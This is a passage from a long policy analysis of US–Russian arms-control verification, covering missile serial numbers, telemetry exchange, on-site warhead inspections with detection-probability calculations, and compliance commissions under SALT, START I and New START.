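Russia could have tried to gain an extra missile in several ways, and each would have conflicted with a different record. If a truck had taken one out of Votkinsk without a notification, the monitors' log would have included a missile that Russia had not declared. If a declared missile had disappeared on its way to a depot, inspectors visiting the depot would have had its number on their list but found no missile with that number.

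Russia also could not simply stop declaring a missing missile. If it lost one by accident, it had to report the date, the likely place and any known circumstances. After a flight test, it had to report the movements of the empty canister, which might otherwise have held another missile. Retiring a type of mobile missile removed that type from the main database, but Russia still had to report the number and location of the remaining missiles every three months.

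The Office of Technology Assessment described a more ambitious scheme called "hot bunking", in which illegal launchers and their missiles would take turns at a legal base. A satellite would never see more launchers there than the treaty allowed, even though the base served a larger force. The extra missiles could use the base's crews and workshops. A short-notice inspection could uncover the scheme if one of the missiles had no number, or had a number assigned to another site.

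A copied number could defeat that check. If Russia had put C-417 on a second canister, an inspector would have accepted whichever of the two was at the base that day. Russia would have had to keep the two canisters apart, which would be manageable for one pair but harder for dozens. A tamper-proof tag that worked as intended would have exposed the copy the first time an inspector read it. Detecting copies was probably the main security benefit the negotiators gave up, though Russia would still have needed to build the second missile without the monitors at Votkinsk noticing.

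Missiles built before the signing were another weak point. They had a number only on the canister, so an inspector could not tell whether the missile inside was still the original. Newer missiles had a number on both the missile and the canister, so a switch risked detection, though perhaps not until the missile was destroyed.

### Missiles that were never declared

Like the INF inspections, the bookkeeping could not reveal a missile that Russia never declared. Such a missile would have had no number on the American list and would not have appeared in any notification. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States was unsure how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built before START entered into force. A registry of AI chips would also miss chips that nobody registered.

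Fetter and Garwin acknowledged that tags could not rule out hidden deployments. But if inspectors checked tags at every known factory, test site and repair shop, a cheating country would need a complete secret system for testing and maintenance. They also noted that a limit would help a cheater in a way a ban would not, because crews could train openly on the legal missiles.

Experts disagreed about whether the Soviet Union would deploy missiles from a secret production line without flight-testing any of them. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, some thought that firing the motors on the ground would be enough. START I partly addressed this by requiring each side to report ground tests of its mobile missiles within five days, with the serial number. The rule covered tests of declared missiles, but secret tests remained hard for satellites to detect.

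Cheating would also have gained either side little. START I did not limit spare missiles for silos and submarines, so either side could legally store extra ones in case it later left the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this would be cheaper and easier than hiding mobile missiles. Like a hidden SS-20, a missile hidden before 1994 would have aged.

In a crisis, a side could also suspend its notifications if it sent its forces out to protect them from attack, which the treaty called an operational dispersal. It still had to give notice of missile launches under a separate agreement.

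### New START numbers every missile and bomber

New START extended unique identifiers to every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber. *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014), by a former senior American negotiator of START I, attributes this extension to the success of the identifiers on mobile missiles. The standard notification form, published by the US Department of Defense, has spaces for the identifiers of both deployed and non-deployed items, the place of the change, and the new total. The two sides exchanged more than 1,700 notifications in the treaty's first 11 months, about five a day.

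Under START I, a spare missile for a silo or submarine had no treaty identifier. An inspector who saw a missile in a depot and one in a silo a year later could not tell from the treaty's records whether they were the same missile. Under New START, inspectors could use the identifiers to tell, so each inspection could also check the records of earlier visits and movements. Ifft mentions the practical difficulty of finding a place on the missile where inspectors could read the number once the missile was inside a silo or submarine tube.

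The wider use of identifiers also made up for some of what the United States lost when its monitors left Votkinsk. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* reports that the Bush administration had agreed to end the monitoring, and that Russia rejected later American efforts to restore it. The organisation, which supports arms control, thought identifiers, notifications, satellites and inspections together would still reveal any militarily significant breach.

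This is plausible for a large breach, since dozens of extra missiles would need launchers, crews and workshops. The system was less able to detect a few extra missiles. In the treaty text reproduced by Aspenia Online (2010), a missile became subject to the treaty when it first left the factory, but no American could read its number until an inspector found it at a base. If Russia had shipped a missile without the required 48 hours' notice and no satellite had been watching, it would have been as hard to find as one hidden before 1994.

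## Sharing missile test data: telemetry from SALT II to New START

START I's serial numbers let American analysts track a mobile missile, but not determine how much weight it could carry or how many warheads it could release. For that they depended on telemetry, the readings a missile transmits by radio during a test flight, such as its acceleration, temperatures and the moment each stage separates. The missile's engineers need these readings to judge its performance, and a rival with antennas in the right place can pick up the same signal.

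### From acceleration to throw-weight

The calculation rests on Newton's second law: force equals mass times acceleration. A rocket motor that pushes with steady thrust accelerates the missile faster and faster, because the missile gets lighter as the propellant burns. The lighter the rest of the missile, the larger the increase. Here is an example with invented round numbers, which ignores air resistance and variations in thrust:

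1. Analysts estimate that the missile's last stage holds 6,000 kilograms of propellant. They can work this out from the size of the motor or, if the fuel is liquid, from how fast and how long it flows.
2. Telemetry shows that the missile accelerates at 20 metres per second squared when the stage ignites and at 50 just before it burns out.
3. The thrust is the same at both moments. If m is the mass left at burnout, then (m + 6,000) × 20 = m × 50, so m is 4,000 kilograms.
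4. The empty stage weighs about 1,000 kilograms. The other 3,000 are the throw-weight, including the device that releases the re-entry vehicles (the dispenser).

The acceleration readings are more reliable than the propellant estimate. If both readings were wrong by 0.1 metres per second squared, the calculated throw-weight would shift by less than 50 kilograms. If the propellant estimate were ten per cent too high, the calculated throw-weight would be 3,400 kilograms, or 13 per cent too high. As with radar measurements of length, though, comparing two tests is easier than measuring throw-weight from one, so analysts could still notice if a later version lifted 150 kilograms more, the five per cent change that SALT II allowed.

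The warhead count comes from the next part of the flight. The dispenser turns, fires small engines to adjust its course, releases a re-entry vehicle, backs away and repeats the process for the next target. Suppose its engines produce 6,000 newtons of force. With the full load of 3,000 kilograms, it accelerates at 2.00 metres per second squared. After the first release, the acceleration rises to 2.18, so the load is now 2,750 kilograms and the re-entry vehicle weighed 250. After eight releases, the acceleration is 6.00 and 1,000 kilograms remain.

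A country could try to hide the missile's capacity by releasing only six re-entry vehicles and rehearsing the last two releases. The acceleration would stop rising after the sixth release, but the telemetry would still show eight sets of manoeuvres.

### The SALT II clause

SALT II limited throw-weight and the number of re-entry vehicles each type of missile could carry, so each side had a claim to some of the telemetry from the other's tests. But the treaty prohibited encryption and other deliberate denial of telemetry only when this impeded verification, and as the Congressional Research Service notes, it did not specify which data were needed for verification. The country conducting the test therefore decided what it could encrypt.

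An American participant in the talks later called the bargain, struck in December 1978, a "Catch 22". In an interview in the Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, he said the Soviets had promised not to encrypt any information covered by the treaty's provisions, then refused to include what the Americans wanted in those provisions. This was one of the concessions that turned him against SALT II.

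According to Humphrey, the Soviet Union had been encrypting telemetry on a large scale since 1974. He suggested that Moscow may have started because its spies had learned about Rhyolite, the American satellite that intercepted such signals. He cited press reports that in January 1980 the Soviet Union tested a new submarine missile, which Americans called the Typhoon, with more than 70 per cent of its telemetry encrypted. Humphrey considered this a direct violation because the encryption made it harder to tell whether the missile exceeded the treaty's size limit.

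The percentage alone could not show that he was right, because much of what a test missile transmits, such as its internal temperatures, has little to do with treaty limits. A country could have encrypted all of that and kept within the clause by leaving the acceleration readings unencrypted, or broken the clause by encrypting only those readings, which might be a small share of the total. To prove its case, the United States would have had to explain which readings it needed and how it used them, which would have shown Soviet engineers exactly what to hide.

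The two governments never settled the argument under SALT II. When President Reagan abandoned the treaty's limits in 1986, he cited encrypted telemetry as one of the Soviet violations, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### What START I required

START I gave both sides more reason to want each other's test data. Article III of the *START I Treaty* assigned each new type of missile the largest number of re-entry vehicles it had carried in a test. Like SALT II, it counted rehearsed releases of re-entry vehicles as real ones. Neither side could test an existing type with more re-entry vehicles than its agreed number. After seven years, the treaty would also cap the combined throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles at 3,600 tonnes.

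Another rule stopped either side from keeping a powerful new missile's warhead count low by testing it with a single warhead. The count could be no lower than 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of its lightest re-entry vehicle, rounded down. For the missile in the example, that is 1,200 kilograms divided by 250 kilograms, or 4.8, so it would count as four warheads even if it had never flown with more than one.

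Under Article X, the two sides no longer had to settle whether encryption impeded verification. Each side could still choose what to measure, but with narrow exceptions it had to broadcast all the measurements its missiles made during a test. The article banned encryption, jamming, transmission in a narrow beam that the other side's receivers might miss, and encapsulation (recording the data on board for later recovery instead of transmitting them).

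The State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* set out what the testing side then had to hand over, within 65 days of each flight (the 1991 text had said 50):

- Tapes of all the telemetry it had broadcast, and of any encapsulated data it had recovered.
- A summary of each tape, with the type of missile, the date, the recording speed, the broadcast frequencies and an account of any gaps.
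- The format of the data: how many bits made up a word, how many words made up a frame, where each measurement sat in the frame, and how the equipment had encoded it.
- The names and conversion factors of the measurements needed to work out the missile's acceleration, the times at which its stages separated, and the times at which it released re-entry vehicles.
- An acceleration profile for the whole powered flight, with at least five values a second and, where possible, a precision better than 0.1 metres per second squared.

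Each side also had to demonstrate its playback equipment and let the other acquire it, with training and spare parts. If the tapes were incomplete or unreadable, the receiving side could complain, and the testing side had 45 days to explain or send new copies.

The format mattered because the signal was only a stream of digits. A missile that sent 100 eight-bit words 50 times a second would produce 40,000 bits a second, and an analyst without the format would first have to work out where each measurement began and ended.

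The protocol required the testing side to label only the measurements in the fourth item. For the rest, the receiving side got the numbers and their positions but not necessarily their names, so an analyst might see a reading rise and fall without being told whether it was a temperature or a pressure. This protected some design secrets while still identifying the data that the treaty's limits depended on.

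There were five main exceptions:

- Each side could encapsulate or encrypt data in at most eleven test flights a year, and in no more than four of any one type that had flown with a dispenser. A flight that used both methods counted twice.
- Encapsulation was allowed only for measurements on a re-entry vehicle while hot, electrically charged gas surrounded it and blocked its radio.
- The American Minuteman II could encapsulate its re-entry vehicle's data throughout the flight.
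- Encryption was allowed for missiles no longer in service, and for two flights a year of one type still in use. The owner had to name that type in advance and could not switch to another until it retired the first.
- Even then, a side could encrypt only data about the missile's front section, after that section had separated from the dispenser or, on a missile without one, from the last stage.

The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* gives the reasons for some of these exceptions. Engineers had designed the Minuteman II to store its data on board, for instance, and redesigning an old missile would have been difficult and expensive. None of the exceptions covered data on the performance of the stages or the dispenser, which provides the evidence of throw-weight and warhead numbers. The treaty also barred both sides from sending that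 information through a re-entry vehicle, whose data they could sometimes encrypt.

The broadcast data and the tapes handed over were checks on each other. If a country altered a tape, it might not match what the other side had recorded for itself. For the same reason, a re-entry vehicle that stored data while its radio was blocked had to broadcast before and after, when possible, so that the other side could judge whether the tape was authentic. Each side chose what to measure, but even if it left out acceleration, it had to give the other side an acceleration profile based on its engineers' best estimate.

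Both governments said they would stop encrypting and jamming telemetry 120 days after signing the treaty, about three years before it entered into force. The two sides then exchanged tapes until 2009. The US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign signals, read Russia's tapes on large processing units that Russia supplied, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Cold War Telemetry Processing Unit*. An annex to the protocol barred each side from publishing the other's data without agreement.

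### Why New START needed less

New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, and inspectors could check the count on a sample of missiles. START I's counting rules had come to overstate the forces badly. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the United States reported more than 5,900 deployed warheads under those rules in July 2009, when the Pentagon put the real figure below 2,200. Under New START, the missile in the example would count as one warhead if it carried one, however many it had released in tests.

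The new treaty also did not limit throw-weight or restrict the development of new types of missile. The State Department's *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010) concluded that none of the treaty's limits required telemetry to verify. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the same point when he announced the treaty.

The United States still wanted to exchange telemetry, but Russia resisted. Russia was developing new missiles while the United States only occasionally tested old ones, so under equal rules Moscow would reveal more. The dispute helped delay the treaty. It began to ease in January 2010, when President Obama's national security adviser and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff went to Moscow. Washington gave up a general ban on encryption, and Moscow agreed to share data from a few launches.

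Under New START, the two sides were to agree each year on how many of the previous year's launches to share telemetry from, up to five each and the same number for both. The country that had conducted the launches picked which ones to share, but it could not encrypt a test and decide later to include it. The treaty's *Annex on Telemetric Information* required each side to give the broadcast frequencies in its notice of any launch it might share, and to leave the signal open. Each side could hide the telemetry from all other launches by any method.

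The recordings came with a summary and a description of the format, as before. But the annex did not require an acceleration profile, and it excluded all data from re-entry vehicles. Unlike START I, it also did not require the format description to include names and conversion factors.

### The critics' case

Senator Jon Kyl, a Republican, warned in November 2009 that the end of START I's checks would deprive the United States of "a significant source of information" about Russian forces. His concern was reasonable for telemetry, because American intelligence agencies had found the exchange useful and New START's rules let Russia withhold the tests that the United States knew least about. Early in the treaty's term, an opinion article in The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, criticized the two sides for agreeing to only one exchange for the year and predicted that Russia would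 choose tests of ageing missiles.

Defenders of New START replied that its verification measures only needed to check the limits it set. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes between the information a government needs to judge compliance and the much broader information its intelligence agencies would like to have. A treaty is a poor way to collect that broader information, because the other side must agree to every item and can ask for the same in return. This is a good answer to the claim that New START was unverifiable for lack of telemetry, though the United States may still have lost useful intelligence.

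The loss is hard for outsiders to measure. START I's recordings of older missiles remained valid for as long as Russia kept those missiles, and American radars could still track any test within range. Some people told reporters that classified technologies could replace the exchange entirely, but the evidence for that is not public. The loss was probably greatest for new missiles whose telemetry Russia encrypted.

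In *Verification After the New START Treaty*, Smith (2020) proposed restoring the ban on encryption and the full exchange of tapes as part of a broader return to counting missiles by how many warheads tests had shown they could carry. He had worked for the Senate Intelligence Committee and drafted its Republican members' classified critique of New START in 2010. New START let a country test a missile with many warheads, deploy it with one, and keep the others in storage, ready to load in a crisis. Smith thought limits on capability were easier to verify and made a sudden expansion harder.

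Telemetry alone would not have solved that problem. The United States could have learned from it that a missile with one warhead had room for eight, but loading the other seven would have broken the treaty only if the total then exceeded 1,550. Smith's remedy therefore depended on changing what the treaty limited, which would have been a significant sacrifice for the United States. By an estimate he cites, Russia could have added about a third to the number of warheads on its missiles, and the United States could have added even more.

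## Spot-checking the declarations: inspections under START I and New START

Telemetry could show how many warheads a missile was able to carry, but inspectors had to open the missile to count how many it actually carried. START I allowed each side ten of these inspections a year, and New START's limit of 1,550 warheads depended on such counts. Other inspections checked the rest of the declarations, including the numbers of missiles, launchers and bombers at each site. Inspectors could see only a small part of the other side's forces in any year, so how they chose what to inspect mattered a great deal.

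### What each kind of inspection tested

The Heritage Foundation lists twelve types of inspection and exhibition under START I, besides the permanent monitoring at factories. The quotas and deadlines in the table come from the inspection protocol published by the U.S. State Department.

| Type | What it tested | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline data | The opening declaration for each site | During 120 days in 1995 |
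| Data update | The latest figures for a site | 15 a year, at most two at one site |
| New facility | The declaration for a site added later | Within 60 days of the notification |
| Suspect-site | Whether a factory was secretly assembling mobile missiles | Each one used up a data-update inspection |
| Re-entry vehicle | Whether a missile held more warheads than the number agreed for its type | Ten a year, at most two at one base |
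| Post-exercise dispersal | Whether a base had more mobile launchers than declared | After an exercise |
| Conversion or elimination | Whether the owner had really converted or destroyed a weapon | When the owner announced the work |
| Close-out | Whether a site had really closed | When a site closed |
| Formerly declared facility | Whether a closed site was back in use | Short notice |
| Exhibitions (three types) | The dimensions of new missiles, and the visible differences between kinds of bomber | When the owner displayed them |

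Despite their name, the suspect-site inspections covered only listed factories, such as one where permanent monitoring had ended. As under the INF Treaty, neither side could use them to enter a site that the other had never listed.

Inspectors did most of their routine checking in data-update inspections. They compared what they found with the declaration, and the State Department's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects* also entitled them to confirm that the site held no other treaty-limited items. At a base for truck-mounted missiles, the host had 24 hours after the team named the base to bring its launchers back from the field. The team then searched the maintenance facility and one parking area of its choice. If fewer than 70 per cent of an air base's bombers would be present, the host had to tell the team before the team set out. The team could then choose another site or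 go home without using up an inspection.

### One warhead inspection

Suppose an American team wanted to count the warheads on a Russian silo missile in 1996. The inspection protocol and the State Department's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections* set out these steps:

1. Arrival: at least 16 hours before landing, the United States sends the names of up to ten inspectors, the airport and the time of arrival. It does not yet name the base or the type of inspection.
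2. Choice of base: between four and 24 hours after landing, the team leader names both in writing.
3. Freeze: within an hour, the base stops any work that could change the number of warheads on a missile. Crews may not open closed silos, start removing missiles from open ones, or start fitting or removing front sections (the part of the missile that holds the warheads). At other bases, mobile launchers stay in their parking areas and submarines stay in port.
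4. Choice of missile: at the base, the leader picks one silo. The inspectors check its position with a satellite receiver, and a reading within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude of the declared position counts as a match. Twelve seconds of latitude is about 370 metres.
5. Opening: from no more than 50 metres away, the inspectors watch the rim of the silo while the crew opens it and takes out the front section. The escorts must show that no vehicle or container entering or leaving the area holds a warhead.
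6. Covers: the crew takes the front section to a room that the inspectors have already searched. The inspectors watch or seal the exits. Out of their sight, the crew removes the shroud, the outer casing over the warheads, and may put covers on the re-entry vehicles. The inspectors can look at the covers beforehand and measure any hard ones.
7. Count: the inspectors look at the front section for up to 15 minutes from a spot the escort chooses, no more than five metres away.
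8. Final search: the inspectors search the room and the space under the shroud, in case the crew has taken a warhead off.

If all the missiles at a submarine base were at sea, the host had to say so before the inspection team left the airport, and the team's leader could again choose another base or go home without using up an inspection. The host also had little say over who came. The IAEA's member states could refuse particular inspectors, but under START I each side could reject a person on the other's list only if that person had been indicted for or convicted of a crime, or had previously been expelled by the side objecting.

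### Covers and tools

The covers hid the shape of the re-entry vehicles and the way the crew had mounted them, but inspectors could still count the separate bulges on the platform. A cover big enough for two re-entry vehicles would make two warheads look like one, so the treaty required covers that let inspectors see whether the missile held more than its agreed number. In 2005 the State Department reported that some Russian covers were too large to meet this requirement. The United States added a step to its procedure for the Trident II submarine missile after a demonstration at Kings Bay, Georgia, in February 2005. According to an American document reposted by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, inspectors could use a measuring device to confirm that the crew had fitted the cover as it had at the demonstration.

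The State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* lists what the teams could use. On a warhead inspection, each American carried a three-metre tape measure, a torch, a pocket calculator, a compass, a roll of tamper-evident tape and two devices for measuring radiation exposure. The team shared two neutron detectors and two satellite receivers, which the host supplied. The list for warhead inspections did not include a camera, but teams had cameras for most other inspections, along with 30-metre tapes and plumb bobs for measuring missiles. They had to repeat each measurement until two results agreed to within one per cent. They could use scales only at exhibitions, to confirm the launch-weight of a new type of missile.

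Inspectors could use the neutron detectors only to check that an object on the front section was not nuclear when the host said it was a decoy or ballast. The Heritage Foundation objected that such detectors might miss a warhead made with highly enriched uranium, and Ifft, who supports the treaties, agrees that this material gives off few neutrons. Firing neutrons at the object would reveal more, but he notes that this would be more intrusive and would need a special facility. The risk of a uranium warhead passing as ballast mattered more under New START, because every warhead on a missile now counted towards the limit.

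### New START: a number for every missile

Under START I, a missile that the parties had agreed to count as carrying ten warheads passed inspection whether it held ten or four. Under New START, inspectors had to confirm the exact number. New START allowed each side ten "Type One" inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight "Type Two" inspections at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the State Department (2010).

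Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, describes the procedure in *Security Through 21st-Century Verification* (2010), an article for the Arms Control Association. The team named the base within four hours of landing, and the freeze began within an hour of that. At a missile base, the host told the team how many warheads were on each deployed missile before the team chose one missile to open and, if the base had any, one empty launcher to check. At an air base, the team chose three bombers and counted the nuclear weapons aboard.

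The order of these steps made a false declaration risky. Suppose a base has 30 missiles and the host has declared one warhead on each, but three carry four. Once the freeze begins, the crews cannot unload those three. The host can admit to the nine extra warheads, which raises its total and may put it over the limit. Or it can repeat the false figures and take a one in ten chance that the team picks one of the three.

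### What ten checks could find

If a fraction p of the missiles carry extra warheads and inspectors check n missiles chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is ten per cent, the chance of finding no violation is 90 per cent for one missile and 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, for ten. Inspectors who check ten missiles therefore have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. The table gives the results for one, two and ten years of inspections, at ten missiles a year.

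| Missiles with extra warheads | 10 checks | 20 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The Congressional Research Service expected Russia to deploy about 400 missiles. If Russia put three extra warheads on 40 of them, it would gain 120 warheads, or eight per cent of the treaty limit, but inspectors would probably catch it within a year. If it did this with only four missiles, it would probably go undetected for several years, but it would gain just 12 warheads, less than one per cent of the limit. Sampling so few missiles was therefore suited to the older American standard of adequate verification, which tolerated small violations.

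The odds of detection, however, depend on the number of overloaded missiles, not the number of extra warheads. Putting seven extra warheads on each of 20 missiles would add 140, more than in the first example, but the chance of detection in the first year would fall to 40 per cent. A cheating government would therefore do better to load a few missiles heavily, which is a reason to worry about large missiles with room for many warheads. New START did not restrict such missiles.

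Inspections deterred long-term cheating much better than a sudden expansion, because the length of a violation matters as much as its size. A government that wanted a lasting advantage would face ten checks every year. With five per cent of its missiles overloaded, its chance of escaping detection would fall from 60 per cent after one year to about 21 per cent after three. A government that loaded its extra warheads a month before a planned crisis would face, on average, less than one check, and even with ten per cent of its missiles overloaded, its chance of being detected would be only about eight per cent.

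A single discovery also might not show whether the host had cheated deliberately. Ifft lists errors in declarations and mistakes by field commanders as minor violations, and a host could use either to explain one extra warhead. That excuse would be much harder to believe if inspectors found seven extra warheads, or extra warheads on a second missile.

The formula also makes assumptions that did not always hold:

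- It assumes ten missile checks a year, but visits to air bases came out of the same quota. If two of the ten Type One inspections went to bombers, the chance of catching a ten per cent violation would fall from 65 to 57 per cent.
- It assumes that inspectors can choose any missile. Submarines at sea were out of reach on the day, and the Heritage Foundation pointed out that New START barred warhead counts on mobile launchers in maintenance facilities. If all the overloaded missiles were in such places, the chance of detection would be zero. The Foundation feared that Russia might declare whole bases to be maintenance facilities. This would have been conspicuous, because the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* required diagrams that showed each base's maintenance facility and basing areas. It would have been harder to notice a few overloaded missiles that stayed in maintenance for too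 long.
- It assumes that inspectors always recognise an extra warhead. If covers or a uranium warhead fooled them half the time, the chance of catching a ten per cent violation in ten checks would fall to 40 per cent.
- It assumes independent checks, but inspectors chose a base before they chose a missile. Suppose the 400 missiles are at ten bases of 40, and every missile at one base is overloaded. One visit to each base would be certain to find the violation, while two visits to each of five bases would have only an even chance.

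Inspectors could improve on these odds by inspecting sites where satellite pictures or unusual notifications had made them suspicious. But no method of choosing sites would have helped with warheads in storage, which neither treaty limited.

### Inspections in practice

START I inspections began in March 1995. Gottemoeller writes that American teams often stood knee-deep in snow for three or four hours while they discussed the finer points of procedure with their Russian escorts. Relations were formal and sometimes hostile at first, but they improved over the years, and inspectors on both sides began saying, "It's not personal, it's about the treaty."

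Glaser's figure of more than 1,100 inspections under START I averages about 75 a year for the two sides together. Their annual quotas totalled only 56, so the figure must include many inspections outside the quotas, such as the opening round of 1995 and visits to watch missiles being destroyed. Under New START, the two sides together could make 36 inspections a year. Ifft reported in January 2014 that both had been using their full quotas. If they continued to do so, they had made 324 inspections by February 2020, shortly before inspections stopped. Both sides met the treaty's limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*.

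Ifft also counted more than 3,000 notifications under New START. This seems low, because at the rate of the treaty's first 11 months, the two sides would have sent more than 5,000 by the time he wrote. Either they had begun sending fewer notifications or his figure was out of date.

Under START I, the host paid for the inspectors' meals, lodging and transport. Both sides sent teams, so these bills should have partly cancelled out. Permanent monitors cost their own government more than visiting inspectors did, because it paid for their housing, equipment and upkeep. The State Department expected New START to be cheaper and simpler to carry out than START I. Inspections also disrupted military work, since each one halted work on part of a base and required a missile to be taken apart. Gottemoeller says military commanders strongly wanted fewer interruptions, which is one reason New START combined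 several tasks in each visit.

### Was the smaller quota a loss?

The total fell from 28 inspections a year under START I to 18 under New START, which the Heritage Foundation treated as a serious weakening. Gottemoeller replied that the Soviet Union had declared 70 sites for inspection under START I, while Russia had declared only 35 under New START. By that count, inspections per site rose from 0.4 a year to 0.51. This overstates the increase, because many of the 70 sites had closed before START I expired. Thielmann (2010), in *New START Verification*, a paper for the Arms Control Association, put the fall in Russian sites at 40 per cent, which would make the new rate about 0.43, still no lower than the old one.

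The annual number of warhead checks hardly changed either. Both treaties allowed ten, and each check covered one missile, except during New START's visits to air bases. As the Union of Concerned Scientists points out, New START's checks also confirmed the actual number of warheads rather than a maximum, so inspectors learned more from each one.

The critics' stronger argument was that lower limits call for stricter verification. A hundred hidden warheads would have equalled less than two per cent of START I's ceiling of 6,000, but more than six per cent of New START's. Thielmann answered that American satellites had improved greatly and that START I's negotiators had guarded against highly improbable schemes. Knowledge from START I's inspections also helped the United States, but it would gradually go out of date as Russia replaced its missiles.

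Some of the other objections are weaker than they look. The host now had 24 hours to bring inspectors to a site, up from nine, and the Heritage Foundation thought this gave it time to hide things. But the freeze on movement at the site still began within an hour, so moving a missile after that would have been a violation, which satellites might have caught. Inspectors also no longer watched the destruction of mobile missiles, but could view the remains of half the destroyed first stages twice a year. The Foundation feared that Russia would show them the same debris again. Serial numbers partly addressed this, because inspectors could read them on the destroyed missiles and would notice a repeat unless Russia had forged a new number.

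New START dropped START I's suspect-site inspections and permanent monitors, which was a more serious loss than the smaller inspection quota. Both had checked for undeclared production of mobile missiles, and ten more visits a year to declared bases would not have replaced them.

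## Handling suspected violations with no outside judge

A government whose inspectors or satellites found something suspicious could raise it in a consultative commission, where the two parties discussed compliance confidentially and without an outside judge.

### The four commissions

The 1972 agreements created the Standing Consultative Commission. The INF Treaty had a Special Verification Commission, START I a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START a Bilateral Consultative Commission. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)*, the idea of a permanent body came out of the SALT talks, when both sides thought one would help with problems that were bound to arise.

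Each country sent a commissioner, an executive officer and a delegation to the SALT commission, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. For START I, the *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission* provided for a commissioner and a deputy on each side, with advisers and experts. The commissions normally met in Geneva. Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997) gives August 1997 as the end of the SALT commission's 55th session. That averages a little over two sessions a year. By then Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were taking part as well as Russia.

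The commissions could discuss almost anything. *SCC*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, lists compliance questions, interference with satellites, amendments and even proposals for further limits among the SALT commission's subjects. But each side decided what information to provide, neither could outvote the other, and the commission could not punish either side.

The commissions also had little power to change the rules. The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a State Department fact sheet, explains that the New START commission could alter procedures but not the parties' substantive rights or obligations. An amendment to those had to go to the US Senate. Much of the commissions' work was therefore routine. For example, the START I commission agreed on how to confirm the size of submarine missiles'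 first stages and agreed to let diplomats meet inspectors at the airport. *Fifth Session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission Under the New START Treaty* (2013) shows the heads of the two delegations signing that year's decision on the number of launches for which they would share telemetry.

American officials reviewed suspected violations internally before taking them to a commission. In the 1970s, the Heritage Foundation reported, intelligence and policy groups under the National Security Council reviewed the evidence and sent a recommendation to the president, who decided whether to raise the matter with Moscow.

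The SALT commission could work well when the facts were plain. Under the Interim Agreement, the Soviet Union had to dismantle an old launcher for each new submarine tube above 740. By 1976 it had 51 to dismantle and was behind schedule. Before the Americans could complain, the Soviet side admitted in the commission that 41 were late and promised to finish by 1 June. It also accepted an American demand that no more missile submarines begin sea trials until then. The State Department later reported that Moscow had met both conditions, with small departures from the dismantling procedures.

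### Deadlines and secrecy

START I added deadlines for urgent cases. If the United States asked on 1 March for a special session on 20 March, Russia had to answer by 8 March and could not delay the session beyond 30 March. The session could last no more than 30 days, so it would end by 29 April. The United States could also propose a "visit with special right of access" to the site it was worried about, even if that site was not on the declared list. But Russia could refuse, and the protocol set no penalty for refusing.

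The commissions kept their discussions confidential, though the written agreements of the START I and New START bodies were normally not confidential. Confidentiality let a government explain an ambiguous activity privately, or correct a mistake without admitting it publicly, as Moscow did in 1976. Mayhew and colleagues warn that public disputes can harden into fixed policy positions. Legislators still learned some of what was discussed. In September 1979 two American commissioners, Robert Buchheim and Sidney Graybeal, testified about the SALT record in a closed session of the U.S. Senate (1979).

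Confidentiality depended on both governments wanting it. *Arms Control Discourse*, Everard's thesis on the SALT commission, argues that the Reagan administration downplayed the commission between 1981 and 1985, and that press reports of Soviet cheating further limited what it could settle. *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, a 1986 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, claimed that opponents of SALT in the administration had "essentially destroyed" the commission. That is probably too strong, since the article was an attack on the administration's arms policy and the commission was still meeting in 1997.

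### What a government could do if talks failed

A government that got no satisfaction in the commission had four main options:

- Publish the charge. The State Department has issued reports on arms control compliance since the 1980s. President Reagan's report of December 1985 accused the Soviet Union of violating the ABM Treaty, both SALT agreements on offensive weapons, the Limited Test Ban Treaty and several other commitments.
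- Retaliate in kind. Reagan did this in 1986, when he stopped observing the limits of SALT II.
- Suspend participation, as Russia did with New START in 2023.
- Withdraw. The ABM Treaty allowed this on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised a party's supreme interests, according to NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The United States left in June 2002, to build missile defences rather than to answer a violation.

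The threat of these responses was the only enforcement available. In *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Podvig and Woolf (2019) note that the two countries normally designed their treaties to survive a significant violation long enough for the other side to respond. Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, and Woolf, who was a nuclear policy specialist at the Congressional Research Service, compare three disputes that ended very differently.

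### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. A large radar in the interior could track attacking missiles as they flew overhead and guide interceptors to them, which would help a country build the nationwide defence that the treaty banned.

In 1983 American satellites found a radar of this kind under construction near Krasnoyarsk, far from any border. The United States raised it in the commission that year and made the charge public in 1984. Soviet officials replied that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed. They also proposed a definition of the country's "periphery" that would have included Krasnoyarsk.

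The Soviet Union had in fact built an early-warning radar where it was convenient. Podvig and Woolf doubt its military value, because it was unsuited to guiding interceptors, but it still plainly violated the ABM Treaty. The charge became public shortly after Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a nationwide missile defence that was itself incompatible with the treaty, and it helped him answer his critics.

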